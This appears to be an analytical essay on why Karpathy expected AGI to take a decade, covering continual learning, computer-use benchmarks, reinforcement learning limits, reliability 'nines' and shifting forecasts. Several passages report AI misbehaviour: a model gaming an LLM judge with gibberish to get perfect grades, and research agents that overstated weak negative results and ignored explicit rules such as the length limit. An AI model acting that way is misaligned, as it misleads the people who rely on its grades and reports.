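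Training a model on its own reflections is hard because its outputs vary too little. Karpathy gave the example that ChatGPT tells only about three different jokes. If someone asks a model ten times to think about a chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. A model that trains on too many such answers gets worse. Karpathy was not sure that the problem was fundamental. He thought developers could probably push a model towards more varied output, but it might drift into rare words or a language of its own.

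In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel had already made the fullest case that this gap kept agents out of jobs. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what worked with the audience, but the models did not improve in this way, however much he changed their instructions.

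He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker using only those notes. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, once he had shown it his own rewrites. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his taste. He guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped completely.

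This gap explains some of the failures of 2025 well, such as agents ignoring a project's conventions after a maintainer had corrected them, but it explains others poorly. On the *Remote Labor Index*, agents received the brief and all the files at the start, so they didn't need to remember earlier work, yet the best of them still failed at more than 97 percent of the projects. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a reply to Patel's essay. He wrote that agents could not yet match a programmer who had three hours, usually because they were bad agents or simply confused.

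Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job requires a new kind of method. His best guess was that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning with far fewer examples. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable when they are trained on that judgement, and they learn less from each example. He considered both differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He thought fine-tuning (a short round of further training) with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's editing tasks.

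Whether agents can already learn on the job depends partly on what has to change. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes an agent by its weights θ and its harness state s, which includes saved notes and skills. Learning from an experience e is then an update

U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s′).

If the weights stay frozen, only s changes. *Continual Learning Exam* counts this as continual learning as long as the updates are meant to improve later work without damaging earlier abilities. Karpathy's complaint was about the weights. An employer would probably not care whether the weights or s changed if the agent stopped repeating its mistakes.

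The simplest way to keep more information is a longer context window. By November 2026 even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, had a window of a million tokens, according to the company's announcement in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). Filling it once costs ten cents at the model's input price. But a long job eventually fills any window, and the harness then has to summarise. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

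Written notes can persist after a session ends. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) examines a method in which a coding agent repairs a program, gets feedback, rewrites a description of the relevant skill and saves it for later. It is hard to decide when a note applies. A rule the agent learned from errors at the boundaries of a range can end up in its instructions for a sorting problem, where it does not help.

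Notes may also be tied to the model that wrote them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes recorded the other model's shortcuts along with its knowledge. A company that switched to a newer model might therefore lose part of what its agent had learned. The earlier memory research that *Learning on the Job* reviews also did not measure whether agents with notes succeed repeatedly at the same task, which is what an employer would most want to know.

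More optimistically, Patel suggested to Karpathy that a model might learn by itself to keep good notes or adjust its own weights if developers trained it over many sessions and rewarded it for using what it had learned in earlier ones. Pretraining had already given models the ability to learn from examples in their context, although nobody designed it in. Karpathy was not convinced, because a model always starts with an empty context window. That objection is not strong if the model starts by reading its notes, but Patel's proposal was only a conjecture.

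*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) used four benchmarks to compare ways for agents to keep improving after deployment. Putting past experience into the context gave the largest gain of any single method. Adding reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, raised the average further however the agent managed its context. Both methods existed in 2025, so the result favours the view that known methods can provide at least some continual learning.

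Researchers have also tried letting a model edit its weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights was given access to those weights, a set of graded mathematics answers and programming tools, but no way to train. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as an employee's learning does. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint had no independent replication by late November.

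In a December 2025 essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if a human-like learner were close, companies would have little reason to train skills into models one at a time on checkable tasks. That they do so is some evidence that such a learner is not close, but they may do it because it is profitable now. Greenblatt thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job usually held agents back, and that there were easier gains elsewhere.

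The gap remained a year later, when Devotion AI Labs was selling a system to address it. The system learns how an organisation works and adjusts the instructions sent to other companies' models, which otherwise need repeated guidance, like new employees. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, attributes the problem mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily to a basic limit of the architecture. The company has an interest in the problem being real and solvable without new models. Karpathy seems to have been right about the products. At the end of 2026, agents could keep notes, but there was no good evidence that any had improved over six months as Patel's editors did. The research gives less support to the stronger claim that current methods cannot produce such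 improvement.

### Using a computer

At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an early computer-use agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. He told Patel that it was "way too early". An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers now train computer-use agents on top of a language model, which already understands much of what is on the screen. In Universe that ingredient really was missing, and more reinforcement learning would not have been a sensible substitute for it.

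In mid-2025, people disagreed about whether anything similar was still missing. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could then tell an agent to do her taxes, and it would find receipts in her email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel bet against this in his June essay. He argued that an agent has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, that processing images takes more computing power than processing text, and that no archive of people using software is as large as the internet's archive of writing. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they do not show that the method would stop working.

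The most useful test since then is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading a guide, operating an old reimbursement website, finding the right amounts among receipts in email and bank records, and recovering an employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. One of the records is also inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to notice and ask the user.

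A program checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, with an AI model judging a small part of the work. There are two ways to turn the checkpoints into a score, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out for N tasks with scores sᵢ between 0 and 1:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 96 and a binary score of 0. The binary score better indicates whether someone could hand the job over to the agent, and Epoch AI uses it in its chart. AI companies tend to publish the partial score.

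The table gives results from a leaderboard that Steel.dev, which sells tools for AI agents, maintained in late November 2026. Snorkel AI helped write the benchmark.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | benchmark's authors | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | benchmark's authors | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3 | 31.4 |
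| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9 | 32.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6 | not published |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9 | 41.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The benchmark's tasks and grading changed in August, and OpenAI used a subset that runs without internet access, which *RSIAgent* puts at 82 tasks. Anthropic warned that its changes made the Fable 5.1 figure hard to compare with the others. Still, a company's own figure can be close to the benchmark authors' figure. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a partial score of 55.7, less than a point above theirs, and gave Opus 5 a score of 70.6. The rise of about fifteen points between the two models seems too large to be an artefact of testing conditions.

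Agents also became faster. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on the two-minute tasks in a corrected version of the original OSWorld, so it could find buttons and fill in forms. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that on the long tasks, agents lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from their own mistakes. No model in the analysis of task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

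GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both did worst when they had to infer unstated information or keep many items up to date as the situation changed, so vision was not the main weakness either. GPT-5.5 scored higher on tasks that called for visual precision, at 51.2 against 43.9, while Opus 4.7 was better at stopping to ask the user at the right times.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that can keep track of the whole task and catch their own mistakes. It makes the missing-capability argument with better evidence than Karpathy had. However, the best binary scores rose from about 21 to more than 30 within months, without anyone announcing a new kind of system. Karpathy's remark that agents "can't do computer use" described 2025 products fairly but understated what current methods could reach.

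Patel also seems to have won his bet against the tax forecast, if filing an expense claim is a reasonable stand-in for filing taxes. Even on Anthropic's modified version of the test, the best agent completed only about 40% of the tasks.

### Work unlike the training data

Karpathy's third complaint came from his work on nanochat, which he released in October 2025. The program has about 8,000 lines and covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He found coding agents of little use for most of it, and gave Patel one technical example.

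Nanochat trains a network on eight graphics processors. Each processor calculates a gradient from its share of the data, which shows how the weights should change to reduce the error. The processors then have to combine their gradients so that all eight copies of the network stay the same. PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy did not need it, so he wrote his own short routine within the step that updates the weights. The models kept trying to make him use the standard component. They also added error handling that he did not want and called functions that the libraries had retired.

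The models had enough information to avoid this, since the program was short enough for Karpathy to paste all of it into GPT-5 Pro when he had a question. He blamed their memory, saying they had seen the usual way of doing things so often that they misread code that departed from it. He suspected that models with less knowledge might do better, and he wanted a "cognitive core", a smaller model that knows how to solve problems and looks facts up. If he was right, agents would fail more often the more unusual an employer's way of working was, even when they had all the relevant information.

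But the tasks where agents helped him differed from the synchronisation routine in more than one way. Agents were good at routine code and at rewriting a component in Rust, a programming language he did not know well. Rust code is plentiful online, but he also had a working version of the component in another language and tests that would show any error. The synchronisation routine was unfamiliar to the models, and he had to judge for himself whether a change respected his design. The example therefore cannot show whether the models struggled because the code was new or because they got no feedback showing that they had misunderstood it.

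Results from 2026 help to separate the two. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of the model, OpenAI said that Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Nobody had published a solution to the open problems, so the model could not have repeated one. The claim is OpenAI's own, and "helped" leaves it unclear how much mathematicians contributed. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only recombine what they have seen, unless recombining is enough to solve such problems.

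ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly, by putting a system in puzzle environments it has not seen before. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that other developers could not use and 62.7 percent with the neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. With the first harness, it used about half as many actions per level as people did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, pointed out that its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike most of the world. Players also eventually find out whether a move worked.

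Research has no such signal, and the agents failed at it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so the answers were not on the internet or in any training data. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

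The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. The agents then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented negative results as findings, although the experiments were too small to support them.

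Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit rules, including the limit on the paper's length.

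The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably did not cause them. Newer models may do better. For the models of mid-2026, the results suggest a narrower gap than the one Karpathy described. Agents could produce something new when there was a way to check it, but they were poor at judging whether unfamiliar work was good enough and at starting again when it was not.

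### Learning from one final mark

Karpathy criticized how models acquire abilities, saying that "reinforcement learning is terrible". He asked Patel to imagine a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times. Three of the attempts match the answer at the back of the book. Training then makes everything the model did in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns it took before it found the answer.

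In the simplest version of the method, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(attempt).

R is the attempt's mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and b is the average mark, here 0.03. The second factor is the direction of weight change that makes that attempt more likely. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every token in it gets the same multiplier, R − b, which is 0.97 in the three right attempts and −0.03 in the 97 wrong ones.

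Suppose a useless detour appears in 30 percent of attempts, whether right or wrong. On average, the three successes push it up by 3 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.873, and the 97 failures push it down by 97 × 0.3 × 0.03, also 0.873. Training therefore does not systematically reward detours. But with only three successes, the detour appears in at least two of them by chance about 22 percent of the time, and the model then learns a bad habit. Averaging over many more problems removes this noise but takes a lot of computing. The method is wasteful, but nothing in this arithmetic shows that it could not produce a capable agent.

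The waste grows with the length of the task. An attempt that takes two hours still gets a single score, which training applies to everything the agent did. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said that a person who had solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts had been good ideas, and that he saw nothing like this in the training of language models.

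The obvious improvement is to grade each step, usually with another model as the judge. Karpathy described a case in which a model's grades suddenly became perfect, although its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this was in the judge's training data, and the judge happened to rate it as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject this string, but the next version will have other weaknesses, and the model will find them during training. Karpathy thought such a judge might work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

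The trouble with judges fits METR's explanation of why agents passed a project's tests but wrote poor documentation. It does not explain why agents were so far behind in 2025 and improved so quickly afterwards. According to Karpathy, most of that year's progress came from longer runs of reinforcement learning, a method he called terrible. He expected the method to need perhaps three to five more changes as large as the earlier shift to reinforcement learning. He had seen papers that tried to add a stage of reflection and review, but none had convinced him that it worked at full scale.

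Better judges might not be enough either, because a model that can recognise faults in a paper can't necessarily plan a better one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers gave useful criticism, but the agents made little use of it.

### Deeper objections

Karpathy considered these gaps surmountable. Some other prominent researchers think the trouble lies deeper, and they do not agree with each other about where.

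Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. If Sutskever is right, Karpathy's separate gaps partly result from one weakness, and a model trained on expense claims will probably struggle with insurance claims. The fall from 83.5 percent on OSWorld's short tasks to 20.6 percent on the long ones is roughly what his view predicts, though Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles fit it less well.

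Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the separation of training from use. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that nobody needed the phrase "continual learning" before the current wave of AI, because all learning is continual. He estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience instead of from human writing. They argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so agents have to keep correcting their approximations.

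Sutton is more hopeful than Karpathy on one point. A network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one reason developers do not keep training a released model on each day's work. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with a training method that he and his colleagues developed. He too has a company to promote, and a cure for forgetting would not by itself show that an agent can learn office work without first reading human text.

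Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about that starting point. He told Patel that animals do not learn everything from scratch, and gave the example of a zebra, which can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built in the ability. He sees pretraining on human text as a practical replacement for evolution. Patel objected on Sutton's behalf that evolution supplies a way of learning, whereas pretraining mostly supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both, and granted that the knowledge might be getting in the way.

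Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He thinks text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves, and he favours systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data. This objection applies more to robots than to the office agents of 2025, which work mostly with text and screens. But LeCun also believes that planning a long task requires the same kind of internal model, and if he is right, the objection matters for office work too.

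In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such lists of gaps with a measurement. They compared AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 percent overall and zero for storing long-term memories. They regard a large context window as a workaround that hides this absence. Their result matches Karpathy's view of which ability was most clearly missing. But these are scores for particular models, and GPT-4 had scored a little under 30 percent on the same scale, so current methods had also made rapid progress on most of the other abilities.

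### How much the failures count as evidence

Agents failed often in 2025, and the gaps above would have made them fail. It is tempting to conclude that the failures support the gaps. They do so only to the extent that the failures were less likely if no capability was missing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(failures | capability missing) / P(failures | nothing missing).

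The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence favours neither side, however striking it is.

"Nothing missing" covers both the executives' forecasts and the slower start that *AI 2027* expected. The table gives the same starting probability to each of these two views and to the view that a capability was missing. The middle column contains rough guesses for illustration.

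| View | Before | Chance of failures like those of 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough, and agents will do employees' work in 2025 | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Current methods are enough, but need more years of training | 33% | 90% | 46% |
| Current methods lack a capability | 33% | 95% | 49% |

The failures nearly rule out the executives' view but barely distinguish the other two, which have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. Someone who compares the missing-capability view only with the executives' forecasts gets a ratio of 9.5 and may think that view is nearly proven.

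The weak point in this calculation is the 90 percent. *AI 2027* forecast stumbling agents in a report published in April 2025, before most of the disappointment, which counts against the objection that people who trust current methods revised their expectations afterwards. With 60 percent instead, the ratio is about 1.6, which would move someone evenly divided between the last two views to 61 percent for a missing capability. That is some support for the conclusion, but well short of the confidence some people had in it.

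Evidence about a particular gap can shift the odds more, in either direction. The share of long computer-use tasks that the best agents finish rose from about 21 percent with Opus 4.8 to about 31 percent with Opus 5. That rise might have had a 30 percent chance if current methods could not produce good computer use and a 60 percent chance if they could, so the likelihood ratio is one half and the odds of a missing capability fall by half. At the end of 2026, agents still did not improve on the job as an employee does. That might have had a 90 percent chance if a capability needed for continual learning is missing and a 60 percent chance if companies merely had easier gains to pursue, so the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise by half. These ratios should not be multiplied together, because an agent could become excellent at operating software and still retain nothing from one day to the next.

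## Where the estimate of ten years came from, and how other forecasts moved

Karpathy's list of gaps doesn't explain why closing them would take ten years rather than two or thirty. He gave two reasons for his estimate in the October 2025 interview that Willison wrote about. He had watched AI forecasts fail for about 15 years, and he had spent five years working on self-driving cars, which took a long time to go from impressive demonstrations to a usable product. Other forecasters relied more on measurements of agents. In 2025 many of them moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them much earlier.

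### Fifteen years of failed predictions

Patel asked Karpathy why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had a general intuition from seeing many people's predictions and how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. He did not estimate a time for each missing ability and add them up.

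Later in the interview he said that very reputable people had repeatedly predicted fast progress and been wrong throughout his career, and he attributed much of the excessive optimism to fundraising and competition for attention. He also thought researchers had several times tried to build agents too early. The work on Atari games from about 2013 and his own work on web-browsing agents at OpenAI were both attempts to build complete agents before there were language models to base them on.

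This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast of one or two years. It is weaker evidence for choosing between five and fifteen, because the failed forecasts he described were all too early. He also said that two or three sudden shifts had changed the whole field during his career, and he expected more. At that rate, a decade would include one or two.

According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away*, Karpathy expected progress to come from many small steps in training data, model design, learning methods and hardware rather than from one breakthrough. His estimate of ten years is therefore mostly the time needed to complete those steps, which is a milder claim than saying that current methods have reached a dead end.

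Karpathy called his ten-year timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but also "very bullish" by any normal standard (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). The comparison implies that those predictions put AGI one or two years away. Elon Musk did expect it in 2025 or 2026, but Altman's forecast was about 2030, only roughly half as far away as Karpathy's.

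### Equal work for each nine

Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and said many of his intuitions came from there. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took him for a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. In October 2025 he still did not consider the problem solved. Waymo had few cars, and they did not pay for themselves. He also suspected that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he admitted he was guessing about the details.

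He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. Each added nine cuts failures to a tenth but, in his experience, takes the same amount of work, so most of the work may remain even when a demonstration looks nearly finished. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

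He thought the same would hold for software that people depend on, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions. He made an exception for vibe coding, in which people let a model write a program without caring much how it works. He said failures may also be less serious in many other jobs.

The ten-year figure does not come directly from the history of self-driving. Eleven years had passed since Karpathy's ride in the Waymo, and 39 since the self-driving truck. When Patel spoke of self-driving taking a decade, Karpathy objected that it still wasn't finished. Any estimate has to come from how quickly each additional nine of reliability is achieved.

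### Patel's objections

Patel thought the comparison with self-driving cars made agents look slower than they would be. Much of the time in self-driving, he thought, had gone into giving cars basic perception and enough common sense to handle something new, such as a person waving the car down the road. Language models already have much of that understanding. Putting agents into a new kind of work might then be like moving a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the models were more general than a driving system, but he wasn't sure how much work this saved developers, since the models were still fallible and had many gaps.

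Karpathy conceded more on speed and cost. Patel argued that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model that can drive it, while most office work can wait for a larger one. Karpathy called this roughly right, although he said that serving knowledge work to a whole economy would also bring some limits on speed. Patel also pointed out that each additional self-driving car has to be manufactured, whereas another session with a model costs little. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He expected law, insurance and public resistance to slow agents as they had slowed cars, and wondered what the equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be.

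They also compared the consequences of mistakes in driving and software. Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Agents produce code constantly, so they would do seven years' worth of work in far less time. Karpathy thought software might be the harder problem in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things that people do.

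Patel's argument about general understanding is mostly about how soon an agent reaches 90% reliability, the first nine, while Karpathy's is about the later nines, which depend on rare cases. Language models may help with rare cases too, as the example of the person waving in the road suggests, but nobody had measured by how much.

### How long four nines would take

Karpathy never turned the march of nines into a date, but his figures allow a rough calculation. By his account, Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which is one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks needs four more nines to reach 99.999 percent, which would take about 7 to 10 years at that pace.

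METR's time horizons give another estimate. If an agent fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's first model, its chance of failing a fixed task, such as one that takes a person an hour, is roughly inversely proportional to its 50% horizon once failures are rare. Cutting failures tenfold then requires a horizon ten times as long, which is about 3.3 doublings (log2(10)).

METR's fitted curves are flatter. With slope β, cutting the odds of failure tenfold requires a horizon 10^(1/β) times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.58, so the horizon must be 53 times as long, which takes 5.7 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach four nines (99.99% reliability) if the horizon doubles every four months, which is about the recent rate, or every seven months, the long-run rate. The middle row uses the slope Opus 4.5 would have if its 80% horizon were twice METR's original estimate.

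| Assumed success curve | Doublings per nine | Four nines, doubling every 4 months | Four nines, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| METR's curve, β = 0.83 | 4.0 | 5.3 years | 9.3 years |
| METR's curve, β = 0.58 | 5.7 | 7.6 years | 13.4 years |

The longest estimate is three times the shortest. The slope and the doubling time contribute about equally to the spread, and Karpathy's estimate of ten years falls within the range. But the calculation assumes that β stays the same as models improve and that the curve holds up to 99.999 percent, where METR has no data.

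The years also count only from when an agent reaches 90 percent on the task in question. On the β = 0.58 curve, Opus 4.5 reached 90 percent on tasks of about seven minutes. To do so on an eight-hour task, an agent on the same curve would need a 50% horizon of about 350 hours, more than four doublings beyond the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

Many agents were still less than 90 percent reliable on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how much the company's agents contribute to its own research, reports that they succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of tasks that involved launching such runs, and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models.

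The pace there depends on task length. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the success rate doubled between March and October 2026, which multiplied the odds of success by 2.9. At that pace a tenfold improvement takes about 15 months, somewhat faster than at Tesla. But a curve fitted to OpenAI's figures puts success on 13-minute tasks at 80 percent in March and only about 83 percent in October, and at that pace the same improvement would take eight years. The eight-year figure is very unreliable, because 13 minutes is far shorter than the task lengths in OpenAI's figures.

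Nines that take equal amounts of work also don't have to take equal amounts of time. At Tesla's pace of two years per nine, four nines would take eight years. If developers of agents started at that pace and doubled their effort every two years, they would finish the same work in under four years. Karpathy did not say whether he had allowed for such growth.

### Which jobs need five nines

How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on what a failure costs when nobody notices it in time. If a finished task is worth $50 to a company and an unnoticed failure costs it $500, handing the task to an agent without checking the result pays off when the agent succeeds more than about 91 percent of the time. If the failure costs $5 million, the agent has to succeed 99.999 percent of the time.

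Few office tasks are in the second group, though it includes unsupervised access to a company's live database and code that guards personal data. Volume also matters. An agent that does a thousand tasks a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99 percent reliability, but only about one every hundred days at 99.999 percent.

Checking an agent's work can supply some of the nines of reliability. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten failures adds one nine, and a second reviewer who catches nine out of ten of the failures the first missed adds another. Two such reviewers could raise the reliability of an agent's work from three nines (99.9%) to five (99.999%), though this would take up the reviewers' time.

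Karpathy's two standards therefore require different levels of reliability. He described an agent as an employee or an intern, and employers don't expect an intern to be right 99,999 times out of 100,000, because they check interns' work. If an intern's job needs 99 percent reliability, an agent at 90 percent is one nine away, or about two years at Tesla's pace. The march of nines supports a ten-year estimate for work that must almost never go wrong. For ordinary jobs, the estimate has to rest mostly on the other gaps, such as the inability to learn on the job, and for those Karpathy offered only his intuition.

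### Longer forecasts in 2025

Karpathy was not alone in expecting a longer wait. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalled recording a video around the start of 2026 on why many AI experts had longer timelines than a year earlier. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward shorter timelines.

Forecast dates usually combine a judgment of whether current methods are enough with a guess at how fast they are improving. Ryan Greenblatt partly separated the two in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought it unlikely that agents would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by the start of 2028. He now thought that fully automating AI research before then would probably require a large breakthrough that broke the trend. He saw a reasonable case that steadily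 growing time horizons should raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but he did not think this outweighed his disappointment that 2025 had brought no unusually fast progress.

The trend explains his doubt. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and a working month is about 167 hours. To reach a working month by January 2028, the horizon would have had to double about every 3.3 months, faster than METR had found even for the models of 2024. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. From there, doubling every four months would be enough, which is close to the recent pace. The two horizons come from different versions of METR's task suite, and on companies' own research tasks the 80% horizon was still only minutes. Even so, the required pace was closer to the trend than it had been in 2025.

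### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates several times. Its forecasts use milestones defined by what an AI company would do. An Automated Coder is an AI system that would make the company rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is one that the company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives dates for AGI without using such a test.

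| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 (start of 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 (start of 2026) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
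| Hassabis | AGI | 2030 to 2035 (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to coding agents. Newly measured models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

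By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different method, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It estimated how many times faster AI made software engineers at the leading companies, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder grew exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the speed-up needed at 20 times, and the doubling time of the remainder at 5 months. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028.

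These inputs are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put the speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in spring 2026. But the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and METR's developer trial had found that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up. Kokotajlo allowed for some exaggeration and used the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times suggested by METR's second trial as a rough lower bound.

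The largest jump came in November, after METR estimated that AI was considerably speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speedup. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, about eight years before the end of Karpathy's decade.

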